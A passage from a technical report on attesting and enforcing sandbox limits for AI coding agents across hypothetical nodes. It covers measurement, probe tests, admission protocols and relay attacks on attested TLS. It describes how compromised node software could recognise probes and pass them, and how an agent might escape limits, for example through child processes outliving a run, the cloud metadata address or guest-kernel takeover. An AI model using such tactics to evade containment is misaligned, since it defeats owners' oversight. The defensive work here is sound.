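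The design assumes that measuring code is enough to describe what the code will do. Sailer and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption can fail. They gave the example of a machine running the Apache web server, whose settings file could have the expected hash and still have no effect. An administrator can start Apache with an option that names another file, or use a link to redirect the file's name. Someone could also change the file between measurement and use. The kernel can detect that a program opened a file, but not whether the program treats the contents as settings.

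Sailer and colleagues therefore let programs have the kernel measure the files they load, and modified the bash shell to do this for scripts. If anyone tried to open a measured file for writing while a program was using it, the kernel added a random value to the TPM register, which made attestation fail until the next reboot. Relying on each program to measure its own inputs adds to what the verifier must trust. On node B, a reviewer would have to confirm that the proxy measures its list of hosts. Some inputs, such as the orders in a shop's database, have no approved hash because nobody can predict their contents. Sailer and colleagues also left the measurement of access-control policy to later work, although such policies often confine agents.

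*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposes attesting behaviour directly. The relying party writes a check in portable Java code and sends it to the remote machine, where a trusted Java virtual machine runs it and reports the outcome. This virtual machine is a program that executes Java code, not a VM like those on nodes B and C. In one prototype, the check watched an application's messages on a file-sharing network and confirmed that it announced only its own address and offered only files that existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds with or without the check. In another prototype, a server tested the speed and arithmetic accuracy of volunteers' computers before giving them work in a search for prime numbers.

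This approach still needs hashes. The relying party has to trust the Java virtual machine, its standard libraries and the operating system, so Haldar and colleagues attest all three in the usual way. They include the libraries because an attacker could replace the standard class that enforces security with a weaker one. The prototype had no security chip, so its chain of certificates began at the operating system. It also worked only for programs in Java's portable format. A coding agent compiles and runs native programs, which a Java virtual machine would not monitor.

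Node B nevertheless works in much the same way. The verifier identifies the proxy by its hash, and the proxy then applies a policy chosen by the owner of run R to any program that uses the network.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble made the third proposal, that a platform attest properties, such as strict separation between processes, without revealing its configuration. They worried that a film distributor, for instance, could use attestation to refuse all but the most common operating systems, and that a quote shows an attacker exactly what a machine runs. Under their proposal, a trusted third party would evaluate a configuration and certify that it has the property. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, described this as translating the demanded properties into concrete configurations and back.

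The relying party must then trust whoever evaluated the configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted any misbehaviour by this third party to be detectable, but their paper does not cover how to evaluate a configuration. They wrote that determining a configuration's properties is difficult in practice, if not impossible. Their long-term hope was proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof about its behaviour.

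*Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar idea developed at IBM, in which a trusted proxy receives the measurements and passes on only the properties. The paper notes that a relying party might trust a software distributor to state which files belong to a product without trusting it to certify that the product is secure. The distributor would then vouch for the product's identity, and a separate certifier would vouch for its security. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) later provided a cryptographic protocol, and *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Sadeghi, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) sought to remove the third party.

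### Why hashes remained usual

Any machine can compute a hash quickly, but attesting to a property requires an evaluator, a definition both sides accept, and a new evaluation when the software changes. The alternatives also depend on hashes, so they add work without removing any.

The problems that motivated them are milder in a fleet under one owner. Haldar and colleagues objected that people install any subset of a program's patches. Ten independent patches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and a verifier would need a reference value for each. An organisation that builds one host image for all its nodes approves a single combination of patches. Poritz and colleagues conceded that hash-based attestation can be practical and efficient where configurations are fairly stable, as in an enterprise network, and that privacy may not be a concern there. Node C's operator might prefer not to reveal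 its host's configuration, but the confidential VM's quote mostly describes an image that the owner of run R built.

A certified property would be most useful where the owner can't do the review, as with the traffic filter on node C's host. An auditor could certify that a particular host configuration enforces the network limit. The owner would still need evidence that the host is running that configuration, and the confidential VM's quote doesn't provide it.

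AEGIS instead assesses behaviour by recording what an agent does. A collector in each node's kernel logs the files an agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. By default, it sends a signed bundle every second to a verifier, which compares the record with the agent's constraints. The evidence can therefore show that an agent has stayed within its limits so far, which is weaker than showing that it cannot leave them. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the collector, and acknowledge that if a profile omits a resource, the verifier can't detect the gap. On node B, a collector in the host's kernel would also miss system calls that the agent makes to its guest kernel.

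### Applying the statements to run R

The tables below sort the evidence for run R into what the verifier attested, what someone tested and what nobody has checked. The entries are invented but plausible. In this example, node B's IMA policy covers the proxy, hypervisor and supervisor together with their startup settings, the owner's credential broker runs on a separate server, and the owner built the VM image for node C.

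Node B:

| Dimension | Attested | Tested | Only declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Hypervisor and supervisor | Reads outside the repository and writes outside the scratch directory fail | The full list of directories shared with this microVM |
| Network | Proxy and its startup settings | Connections to a third host, to port 80 and around the proxy fail | The full list of hosts for this run |
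| Kernel interface | Hypervisor, host kernel and guest kernel | The agent's kernel is not the node's | The list of host devices attached to this microVM |
| Credentials | Nothing, because the broker is elsewhere | A search of files and environment variables finds no standing secrets | What the repository service allows the run's token to do |
| Resources | Host kernel, which enforces the cgroups | A program cannot fill more than 8 GiB or use more than 4 CPUs | Nothing further |
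| Lifetime | Supervisor | An earlier trial run ended on time and left no files for the next | Deletion of this run's data from snapshots and backups |

Node C:

| Dimension | Attested | Tested | Only declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Guest kernel and mount policy in the VM image | Forbidden reads and writes fail in the same image on the owner's machine | Nothing further |
| Network | Nothing, because the filter is on the host | A connection to a third host fails at the time of the test | The filter's rules, and whether they will stay in place |
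| Kernel interface | The run has its own kernel in a protected VM | The agent's kernel is the one in the image | Nothing further |
| Credentials | The VM's public key, to which the broker can tie tokens | A search of the image finds no secrets | What the repository service allows the run's token to do |
| Resources | Nothing | A program cannot fill more than 8 GiB or use more than 4 CPUs | Whether the host will keep the VM at that size |
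| Lifetime | Nothing | The broker refuses new tokens after 30 minutes | Whether the company stops the VM and deletes its disk |

The gaps on node B mostly concern settings that arrive with the run. A fixed set of reference values can't include run R's list of hosts, because the list differs between runs. The supervisor could hash the list and extend a TPM register before it starts the microVM. The scheduler wrote the list, so it can compute the expected hash and give it to the verifier. This would move the full lists of directories, hosts and devices into the "attested" column, as long as a review has shown that the supervisor applies the same lists it measures.

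Resource limits on node B need less of this because each is a single number. Trying to allocate slightly more than 8 GiB tests the memory cap fairly directly. No single attempt tests a list of allowed hosts as directly, because a failed connection shows only that one host is missing from the list.

Node C's filesystem entry combines a test with attestation. The owner tests the image on a trusted machine, and the quote shows that node C started the same image. The test result therefore applies to everything inside the image on node C, at least until an agent takes over the guest kernel that enforces the mount policy. The network, resources and lifetime entries remain weak because the test doesn't cover what the host does. The owner's rule requires both a test and attestation for any component someone else controls, so node C doesn't yet meet it for those three dimensions.

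### Limits enforced away from the node

Node B's quote would be the same if the cluster had no firewall, so when a limit depends on such a firewall, the evidence has to come from the firewall or the service that manages it. All five statements apply again, and binding needs particular attention because a firewall usually identifies a sender by its network address. If node B's microVMs share one address, the firewall cannot apply one list to run R and another to its neighbour.

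AI Engineer points out that once an attacker controls a host, any broker or firewall that the host controls no longer counts as protection. A firewall outside the host has the advantage that it can still work, but only if the attacker has no other route out, which depends on how the cluster's network is built.

Node B's evidence also doesn't cover web search or other tools that a model provider runs on its own servers. The owner could turn such a tool off in the provider's account settings. The evidence would then be the provider's word plus a test, in which the owner asks the model to fetch a page from a server the owner controls and checks whether a request arrives. Alternatively, a gateway on node B that already adds the provider's key to each request could also remove the tool from the request, and the node's evidence can cover that gateway.

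For credentials, the service that receives a token decides what the token can do. A broker's record that a token has expired doesn't prove that the service has stopped accepting it. AI Engineer describes a documented case in which Vault, a program that issues temporary passwords, could not revoke a database password at its expiry time because the database was unavailable. The guide recommends keeping separate records of a token's expiry, the attempt to revoke it and its status at the receiving service. After run R ends, the owner can also try the old token on the repository.

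### Probe tests

Because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass every probe test, AI Engineer's guide pairs each promised limit with a permitted action as well as a forbidden one. For run R, the pairs might be:

| Dimension | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Read the repository and write to the scratch directory | Write to the repository, read another run's directory, or follow a link out of the scratch directory |
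| Network | Connect to both permitted hosts on port 443 | Reach a third host by name, by address, over UDP or through a redirect |
| Kernel interface | Compile and run the project | Open a device or management socket that belongs to the host |
| Credentials | Fetch the repository with the run's token | Fetch another repository, or use the token after it expires |
| Resources | Complete a normal build | Fill more than 8 GiB, or use more than 4 CPUs' worth of processing time |
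| Lifetime | Return the results | Keep a child process alive after 30 minutes, or find a file that an earlier run left |

Tests of forbidden network access should include the cloud metadata address, a local address where many cloud machines can obtain credentials. A rule that blocks only the public internet may leave this address open.

The forbidden attempt should differ from the permitted one as little as possible. AI Engineer describes such a test in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running microVMs. The test makes system calls that the filter allows, then changes the restricted arguments and checks that the filter refuses the calls. For run R, trying port 80 on a permitted host tests the port rule better than trying it on a forbidden one, which the host rule would block anyway.

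Whoever runs the test also has to establish why an attempt failed, since a connection may fail just because the target is switched off. The owner can rule this out by using their own server as the forbidden host, confirming from outside the sandbox that it responds, and then checking that no packet from the sandbox reached it. A memory test can also mislead, because Linux can grant a program more memory than it is later allowed to use, so the test program has to write to the memory it requests.

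Testing a resource limit can do damage if the limit is missing. A program that fills memory on node B could stop other runs, so the organisation should try it on a node with no other work. Testing lifetime takes at least two runs, with the second searching for files that the first left behind. Leftover files are a realistic risk on platforms that reuse sandboxes. According to AI Engineer, Amazon's Lambda service can keep temporary files between uses, even when it resets an environment after a failure.

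The probe has to start the same way as the agent. If the sandbox's launcher leaves a forbidden file open and passes the handle to the agent, a probe started separately may not inherit it. That probe would then try to open the file by name, fail, and report that the limit holds. Launching the probe with the agent's own command and listing the probe's open files would reveal the handle.

A probe test of a network rule tries only a tiny sample of the possible connections. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. If the proxy's list wrongly included one extra address, trying 1,000 addresses at random would have about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of finding it. Probes should aim at likely mistakes, such as the node's own services and the metadata address. Comparing the list's hash with the approved list's hash would detect the extra address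 every time, if the other four statements hold.

### When software on the node recognises the test

Anyone who controls node B's software can make probes pass. The software only has to recognise the test program, its usual target or the moment before a run starts, then apply strict rules to the probe and loose ones to the agent. This can also happen by accident, for example if the cluster applies its network policy to containers with a certain label and only the test container has that label.

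Unpredictable tests help when the software being tested can't tell them from the agent's own actions. Suppose an intruder's proxy lets through one forbidden connection in ten, chosen at random. The chance that twenty probes would expose it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the proxy can recognise probes, it can block all of them and let through everything else, and the chance of exposing it falls to zero however many probes the owner runs. The owner can make probes harder to recognise by running them from the agent's own sandbox, changing their targets and spreading them through the run, but nobody can be sure that this makes them impossible to recognise.

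Haldar and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The relying party supplies a test suite, and a component it has identified by hash runs the tests and signs the results. An intruder would have to defeat that component to forge a result. On node C, the measured VM image could include the test program and return its results over the connection tied to the quote. The operator couldn't alter the results, but it could keep the host's filter rules in place during the test and remove them afterward.

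### LatticeFlow's check for managed agents

Some checks are marked as passed without any probe. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* documents an automated check of the sandboxes in which Anthropic's managed agents run. Agents have administrator rights and full filesystem access inside the sandbox, and the check is meant to establish that neither extends beyond it. The check reads the agent's environment type from Anthropic's interface. If the environment is in Anthropic's cloud, both measures receive 1, the full score. If it is self-hosted, the check raises an error, because LatticeFlow considers isolation there impossible to verify without a scoped penetration test, in which specialists try to break out.

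The error is the right result for node B or C. It means that nobody has established the claim, whereas a score of 0 would suggest that someone had tried to break out and succeeded. The score of 1 is easier to misread. LatticeFlow says it relies on the platform's guarantee, so the score reflects the provider's declaration rather than a test. That may be reasonable for an owner who trusts Anthropic to run the sandbox, but a scheduler that receives only the number can't distinguish this score from the result of a penetration test. The check also covers only two kinds of access, so a full score doesn't show which hosts an agent can reach.

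### Writing down the result

The scheduler needs the verifier's findings in a form it can read. The IETF's general format is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), published in April 2025 as the standards-track RFC 9711. An EAT is a signed set of named claims and their values, in JSON or a compact binary equivalent. It can carry evidence from a node or a result from a verifier. Its standard claims include the nonce, the hardware model, the software version and whether debugging is off.

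One standard claim records how measurements compared with their reference values, with four possible outcomes for each comparison: success, failure, not run, or measurement absent. The last two let a verifier report a gap without presenting it as a pass or a failure, much as LatticeFlow's error does.

Two more IETF documents cover attestation results, though both were still drafts in 2025 and their details could change. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* defines eight entries that a verifier can grade. They cover the node's identity, its hardware, its executables, its configuration, its files, the protection of its memory and of its storage from outsiders, and the data it takes from other systems. Each grade falls into one of four tiers, which range from "affirming" to "contraindicated" and include one for no judgement. *EAT Attestation Results* puts these grades in an EAT and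 adds an overall status, which cannot be better than the worst grade.

None of the eight entries describes a limit on an agent. The file entry is especially easy to misread, because it grades whether the verifier recognised the contents of certain directories, not which files run R can read. The memory entry covers what outsiders can see, which matters for node C's operator but not for an agent inside the VM.

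The standard entries therefore have no ready place for a claim per dimension, but an EAT can carry one. The format allows additional claims, and a group can define them in a profile, a document that sets out what a token must contain. A profile for agent hosts could have one entry for each of the six dimensions and record the basis for each of the five statements. The network entry for node B might contain:

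| Part of the entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Limit | Hash of run R's list of hosts and ports |
| Identity | Attested: the proxy's hash matches its reference value |
| Effect | Tested and reviewed for this release |
| Configuration | Attested for the startup settings, declared for the run's list |
| Coverage | Tested: attempts to bypass the proxy failed |
| Binding | Declared by the supervisor |
| Source of the test results | Signed report from the test service, with the time |

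The verifier did not observe the tests, so its signature alone shouldn't count as evidence of their results. An EAT can contain another token with its own signature, which lets the test service sign its results separately. The manager of a cluster firewall could sign a statement about the firewall's rules in the same way.

Such entries are useful only if the parties agree on what they mean. Two vendors could both define a claim called "network limit", one listing allowed hosts and the other allowed ports. A scheduler that treated the two as equivalent could send run R to a node that lets it connect to any host on port 443. The TRACE specification, which also binds policies into a signed record, is one attempt at a shared format.

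## Admitting a run to an attested node

A verifier's result affects run R only when a service acts on it. The scheduler can exclude a node, an identity service can deny credentials to programs on the node, and a key service can withhold the secrets that the run needs. An owner can use all three and has good reason not to rely on the scheduler alone.

### Filtering nodes by label

A scheduler usually rules out every node that cannot take a run, then picks the best of those left. In Kubernetes, administrators attach labels to nodes, such as `isolation: microvm`, and a pod's definition can require a label. Developers normally write these requirements by hand, and omitting one can put a pod on the wrong kind of machine.

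*Secure Kubernetes Workload Deployment with Automated Enforcement of Cluster-Defined Policies* (Rossi, Facchinetti and colleagues, University of Bergamo, 2025) moves the requirements into one policy for the whole cluster. A developer only labels the pod, for instance as handling European data. OPA Gatekeeper, a policy program, then adds the matching requirement, in this case a node in an EU region. It also checks the completed request and rejects it, with an explanation, if a required constraint is missing or wrong. In tests with 1,000 simulated nodes, these two steps added between 1 and 2 milliseconds per pod. The median scheduling time stayed near half a millisecond, but the 99th percentile rose from about 1.7 milliseconds to between 3.5 and 4.3 because the policies had divided the nodes unevenly.

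Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* documents a similar check for agents, a Kubernetes policy that rejects a sandbox unless its definition names gVisor as the runtime, sets CPU and memory limits, and drops all Linux capabilities, among other conditions. On Google's Kubernetes service, the definition must also select nodes with a gVisor label. The test suite submits one acceptable definition and 17 faulty ones to a Kubernetes API server, without a full cluster. This is a sensible way to test a policy that inspects requests, but a request can satisfy every rule and still land on a node where someone has pointed the name "gvisor" at an ordinary container runtime.

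A node label is unsigned text in the cluster's database, with no nonce or expiry time. Kubernetes lets a node's own management program set most of that node's labels, although Kubernetes can reserve a prefix for labels that nodes may not change. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that isolation depends on accurate labels, and suggest tools that detect a node's hardware and configuration. Such tools typically run on the node, as in Red Hat's design, so a label counts only as "declared" in a claim record.

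The scheduler can avoid relying on outdated or altered results by reading the verifier's signed result directly and checking its age and signature. If the cluster copied the results into node labels instead, the labels would be correct at first, but they would become outdated when a node changed, and anyone with permission to edit node entries could alter them.

### Trusted pools in OpenStack and NIST's prototype

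OpenStack, an open-source system for running clouds, had a scheduler that used attestation results as early as 2012. A customer could request a virtual machine on a "trusted" host. A component called TrustedFilter then queried an attestation service about each candidate and dropped the hosts that failed. By default, it reused a successful result for 60 seconds.

OpenStack's security note OSSN-0059 describes a gap in this arrangement. Restarting a VM on the same host does not involve the scheduler, so a customer could restart a trusted VM on a host that an intruder had compromised since placement. In 2017 the developers deprecated the filter and planned no replacement. Their documentation described it as incomplete, untested and experimental from the start. The filter seems to have been dropped because of neglect rather than any flaw in measured boot, but the restart gap would affect any check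 that runs only when a scheduler chooses a node.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the idea to containers in its IR 8320 series. In *Container Platform Security Prototype* (IR 8320A, 2021), servers first measure their own boot and attest to it. The orchestrator then places containers only on servers that pass. Finally, administrators give servers asset tags, for example for location, which the servers report with their evidence. Unlike labels in the cluster's database, these tags are hard to alter unnoticed, but an administrator may still have entered them wrongly. A companion report, IR 8320B (2022), covers policies for governing such platforms.

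### Credentials for attested nodes

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is the best-known software that implements it. A SPIRE server issues the identities, and a SPIRE agent, which is again unrelated to AI agents, runs on each node. They work as follows:

1. The SPIRE agent proves to the server which node it is on. Depending on the plugin, the proof may be a one-time token, a document that the cloud provider signed, or a signature by a key in the node's TPM.
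2. The server gives the SPIRE agent a certificate for that node.
3. A program on the node asks the SPIRE agent for an identity. The SPIRE agent looks up facts about the program, such as its user account or container image.
4. The SPIRE agent compares these facts with entries that an administrator registered. Each entry also specifies which nodes may host the identity, and the server sends a node only the entries meant for it.
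5. If an entry matches, the program receives a short-lived certificate, which the SPIRE agent renews while the program keeps running.

SPIRE calls the first step node attestation, but the step always identifies the node and does not always establish what software the node started. A one-time token includes no measurements, and SPIRE's standard TPM plugin checks that the node holds a particular device key without checking its boot registers. For run R, the owner would need a plugin that also checks with the verifier, or a rule that removes a node's entries when the node fails verification. The owner would also have to shorten the certificate's lifetime, because SPIRE's default of one hour is twice as long as the run may last.

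### Keys for fresh evidence

A key service makes the narrower decision of whether to release one particular secret now. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how the company added such a service to c8s, its version of Kubernetes for confidential VMs. Usually, a pod gets its secrets by presenting an identity issued by the cluster's control plane, the programs that manage the cluster, including the scheduler. If the control plane issues the wrong identity, the pod gets the wrong secrets. c8s treats the control plane as hostile, so its key service requires evidence of what code is running.

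The company's example is a model provider that licenses its weights to a customer. The provider ships the weights encrypted and controls the policy for releasing the decryption key. A pod that runs a different image, or the same image with different arguments, can obtain the encrypted weights but not the key.

A quote alone could not support this policy because, in its main mode, c8s puts a whole Kubernetes node in one confidential VM, and the processor measures that VM before anyone knows which containers will run there. Two pods on the node therefore have the same evidence, so either could have claimed the other's secrets. Confidential AI had to establish an identity for each workload and bind it to the caller-supplied field of the quote. This was difficult because the interface through which Kubernetes starts containers does not represent pods, and because the containers that fetch secrets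 start before the container whose identity matters. Node B has a related problem because its TPM's quote covers every microVM on the host.

### When the scheduler chooses the wrong node

Suppose a faulty label leads the scheduler to send run R to node A.

| Control | What it relies on | What happens on node A |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler filter | A label, or a result that the scheduler checks | The run starts, because the filter was the only barrier |
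| Identity service | The node's attestation and the registered entries | The run starts but cannot authenticate to the repository |
| Key service | Fresh evidence from whatever requests the secret | The run starts without its secrets, or cannot start if its code is encrypted |

The identity and key services still work when the scheduler is wrong about node A because they do not rely on the scheduler to determine whether the node is suitable. That independence is lost if a program in the cluster automatically registers each newly placed pod for whatever node it is on, because the identity service will then repeat the scheduler's mistake.

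Withholding a credential protects only what the credential gives access to. An agent on node A could still attack the shared kernel or send its instructions to any host it can reach. The owner can prevent this by encrypting the run's code and inputs and by making access to the model depend on the same key service, since the agent can't take any actions without the model.

### One admission for run R

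In this hypothetical example, the owner writes run R's limits in a policy file, computes the file's hash *h*, and gives the run an identifier *r*. The owner registers *h* and *r* directly with the credential service so that the scheduler cannot substitute a looser policy.

1. Shortlist. The scheduler drops node A because its label indicates ordinary containers, and provisionally chooses node B. A wrong label at this point wastes time but does not admit the run.
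2. Preparation. The supervisor on B receives the policy, creates a microVM and configures its limits. It also generates a key pair for this run. The AI agent does not start yet.
3. Nonce. The verifier sends B a fresh nonce *n*.
4. Evidence. The supervisor asks the TPM for a quote whose caller-supplied data is SHA-256(*n* || *r* || *h* || *k*), where *k* is the new public key. It sends the quote with the logs and the values of *r*, *h* and *k*.
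5. Result. The verifier performs its usual checks and recomputes the hash. It then signs a result that contains *r*, *h*, *k*, the claims for each dimension and an expiry time two minutes away.
6. Comparison. The scheduler compares the claims with run R's requirements in all six dimensions. A claim that is missing or marked "not run" counts as unmet.
7. Credentials. The credential service checks the verifier's signature, the expiry time and the registered pair (*r*, *h*). It also applies its own minimum requirements to the claims. If everything agrees, it issues a token that lasts 30 minutes and works only with the private key matching *k*.
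8. Start or refusal. The supervisor starts the agent once the token arrives. If any step fails, it deletes the microVM, and the scheduler tries another node or reports which dimension failed.

The supervisor keeps the private key outside the microVM and uses the token on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds either. Most of the delay would come from handling the evidence, which took Keylime up to a few seconds in the tests described earlier.

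| What goes wrong | What prevents or limits it |
|---|---|
| Node B returns last week's quote | The nonce does not match |
| Someone adds a host to the policy on its way to B | The policy's hash differs from the one the owner registered |
| Another run on B uses run R's token | The token requires run R's private key |
| The scheduler sends the run to node A | The credential service has no acceptable result for A |
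| Node B changes just after the quote | The short expiry time limits the delay, but nothing here detects the change |

The sequence relies on the supervisor to give each key to the right run and to report the policy it applied, so the verifier should accept only a reviewed release of the supervisor.

### Relaying a genuine quote

Suppose an intruder controls node A and can redirect network traffic. The scheduler tries to contact node B but reaches A. A forwards the verifier's nonce to B, receives a genuine quote, and returns it. The enrolment, signature, nonce, replay and comparison checks all pass because the quote is from B. If nothing ties the quote to the party at the other end of the connection, the scheduler sends run R to A.

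Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Computer*, described a version of this and called it the cuckoo attack. Malware on a user's computer forwards the attestation request to an uninfected machine that the attacker owns. The user checks the signature from that machine's genuine TPM and wrongly concludes that the infected computer is safe. One of Parno's remedies was to give the user a trustworthy way to learn the public key of the TPM in the user's own computer, for instance from a code printed on its case.

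The organisation's record of node B's key serves the same purpose. It exposes an attacker who answers with some other TPM, but not one who relays the request to B. The public key *k* in the admission sequence protects against the relay attack. A can forward B's quote, but it can't use the token because it lacks the private key that matches *k*. If A substitutes its own public key, that key won't match the hash in the quote.

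This works only if B's supervisor generates every key that it asks the TPM to quote. If the supervisor accepted arbitrary data from callers, A could request a quote over its own key, and the relay would succeed.

A nonce prevents reuse of old attestation evidence but does not stop a live relay. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an attack on an earlier version of Meta's service for processing WhatsApp messages in confidential VMs. An attacker who compromised one session could have reused that session's evidence on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each new connection in the evidence. A relay passes that value to the genuine machine while the client waits, so the evidence it returns is fresh.

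### Seven ways to bind evidence to TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, starts each connection with a handshake. The client and server agree on encryption keys, and the server usually proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that a compromised server could claim the properties of another machine unless the evidence is tied to the connection. Its design, RA-TLS, ties the server's TLS key to the evidence.

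Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden have since found two separate weaknesses in protocols of this kind. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes one, in designs that send evidence in place of the server's certificate. The client learns what a server is running but not which server it has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different machine. An IETF draft on attestation security attributes these diversion attacks to evidence that lacks a unique hardware identifier. Trail of Bits found a similar problem in its audit of Meta's service, where the evidence was not bound to Meta's own machines, and rated it high severity.

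The other weakness is relaying. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined what implementations put in the caller-supplied field when they send evidence during the handshake. They tested seven possibilities:

| Data in the evidence | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's random value from the TLS handshake | Meta's service |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce from the client | No implementation listed |
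| 3. The early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No implementation listed |
| 4. The server's public key | No implementation listed |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | No implementation listed |
| 6. Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| 7. Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An IETF draft |

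Meta's updated specification uses the sixth method, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

The researchers modelled each method in ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol. The property they wanted can be written as

client accepts (*e*, *x*) and server produces (*e*, *y*) ⟹ *x* = *y*

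where *e* is the evidence, and *x* and *y* are the connection secrets that the client and the server hold. If the property holds, the client and the machine that produced the evidence share the same connection. The researchers defined three levels, depending on which secret is compared:

- Level 1 uses the shared secret from the initial key exchange.
- Level 2 uses the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages.
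- Level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's application data, which for run R would include the repository token.

Each level implies those below it. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, reports that none of the seven methods reached even level 1. The researchers' own binder, which also changes one of the handshake messages, reached level 2. They believe evidence sent only during the handshake cannot reach level 3 without breaking other properties of TLS.

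The attacks differ in difficulty. If the evidence contains only a nonce, an attacker just forwards the nonce. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Against node C and the sixth method, an attack would proceed like this:

1. The attacker obtains the TLS private key from the confidential VM, perhaps through a software bug.
2. The owner's credential service tries to connect to the VM and reaches the attacker's server, which receives the nonce.
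3. The attacker opens its own connection to the real VM with the same nonce and obtains genuine evidence.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the credential service and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The credential service accepts the evidence and sends the repository token to the attacker.

A public key in a quote therefore ties the connection to the VM only while the private key stays inside the VM. This limits what the evidence from Contrast can establish on node C.

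### How much the stolen key matters

Sardar argues that if attested TLS fails whenever the server's private key leaks, the attestation adds little to ordinary TLS and gives a false sense of security. *TEE Anchor* (2026) is more optimistic about designs that bind the server's certificate, concluding that, under its assumptions, the necessary key could leak only through a physical attack. It proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that a client can connect only to those in places where such attacks are infeasible.

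That conclusion seems too strong for general use. Software in the VM normally generates the TLS key, and Sardar and colleagues list ways this can fail without physical access to the machine. For example, a cloned VM may repeat its random numbers, and some AMD processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The quote would not reveal either fault. An agent that takes over the guest kernel might also be able to read the key, which makes the attack more relevant to run R than to a service that runs only its owner's code.

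Even so, the severity score makes the attack look easier than it is. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the flaw in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers' draft notes that Heartbleed, a notorious TLS flaw from 2014, has the same score. But anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed, whereas the Cocos AI flaw is rated as a complex attack that requires local access and some privileges.

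Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw is in one way of attaching evidence to a connection, not in the processors' hardware. He recommends attesting a machine first and provisioning its secrets afterwards. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way. This order helps only if something also ensures that the secrets go to the machine that attested.

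### Responses from implementers and the SEAT group

The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI acknowledged the relay attack publicly in February 2026 and published a security advisory in March. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives no complete workaround, but suggests reducing the risk by keeping firmware current, checking every available field in the evidence, and requiring certificates from both parties.

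In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived and one vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast later that month and a critical one in August. Privasys, another implementer, archived its version in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable.

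The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for carrying attestation over secure connections. By autumn 2026 it had adopted only one document, a description of goals and use cases, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Two competing protocols were still individual proposals. One sends evidence during the handshake and can repeat attestation later, and the other sends evidence only after the handshake. Sardar co-wrote the second, so he isn't a neutral judge between them. However, the ESORICS security conference accepted the relay paper after peer review, and several implementers acknowledged the flaw.

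The later protocol uses an exporter, a value that both ends compute from the connection's secrets. According to slides for an IETF meeting in March 2026, this binds the evidence to a fully authenticated endpoint. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine VM, and the two connections have different exporter values. Evidence from one therefore fails on the other, even if the attacker has the server's TLS key.

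Checking the evidence after the handshake adds a risk that the connection will carry data before the check is complete. In minutes published as IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection too early. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one answer, a system called TLSLatch. It checks that the server's temporary key for the connection originated inside the protected VM, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It requires no changes to applications or TLS libraries. For run R, the credential service can enforce the same order by withholding tokens until it has a valid result.

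### The limits of a bound connection

Properly binding the evidence to the connection prevents one machine from taking the place of another between verification and the delivery of secrets, but it doesn't ensure that the verified machine is the one the owner intended. If an attacker diverts the connection to a different genuine VM with the same software, the evidence will still match the connection. The owner has to require a known machine key or another identifier to exclude that VM.

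Some services don't need one particular machine. In Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a load balancer chooses the VM without knowing who the user is, and any of Meta's approved machines will do. A client still needs to distinguish those machines from an identical one in an attacker's laboratory, where physical attacks are easier. Run R has a similar requirement if its owner accepts any node from a particular company. Establishing a machine's location takes further evidence.

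Binding also does not change what the claims mean. On node C, it can ensure that the repository token reaches the VM that the owner's verifier checked. However, the traffic filter is still on the operator's host, so the scheduler has to refuse the node.

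## Keeping the claims valid during the run

The scheduler admitted run R to node B based on a quote that describes B at one moment. B can change at any point during the 30-minute run. The verifier can request more quotes while the agent works, but a new quote reveals a change only if the change affected a measurement.

### What can change after admission

| Change during the run | Later quote from node B's TPM | Later quote from a confidential VM on node C |
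|---|---|---|
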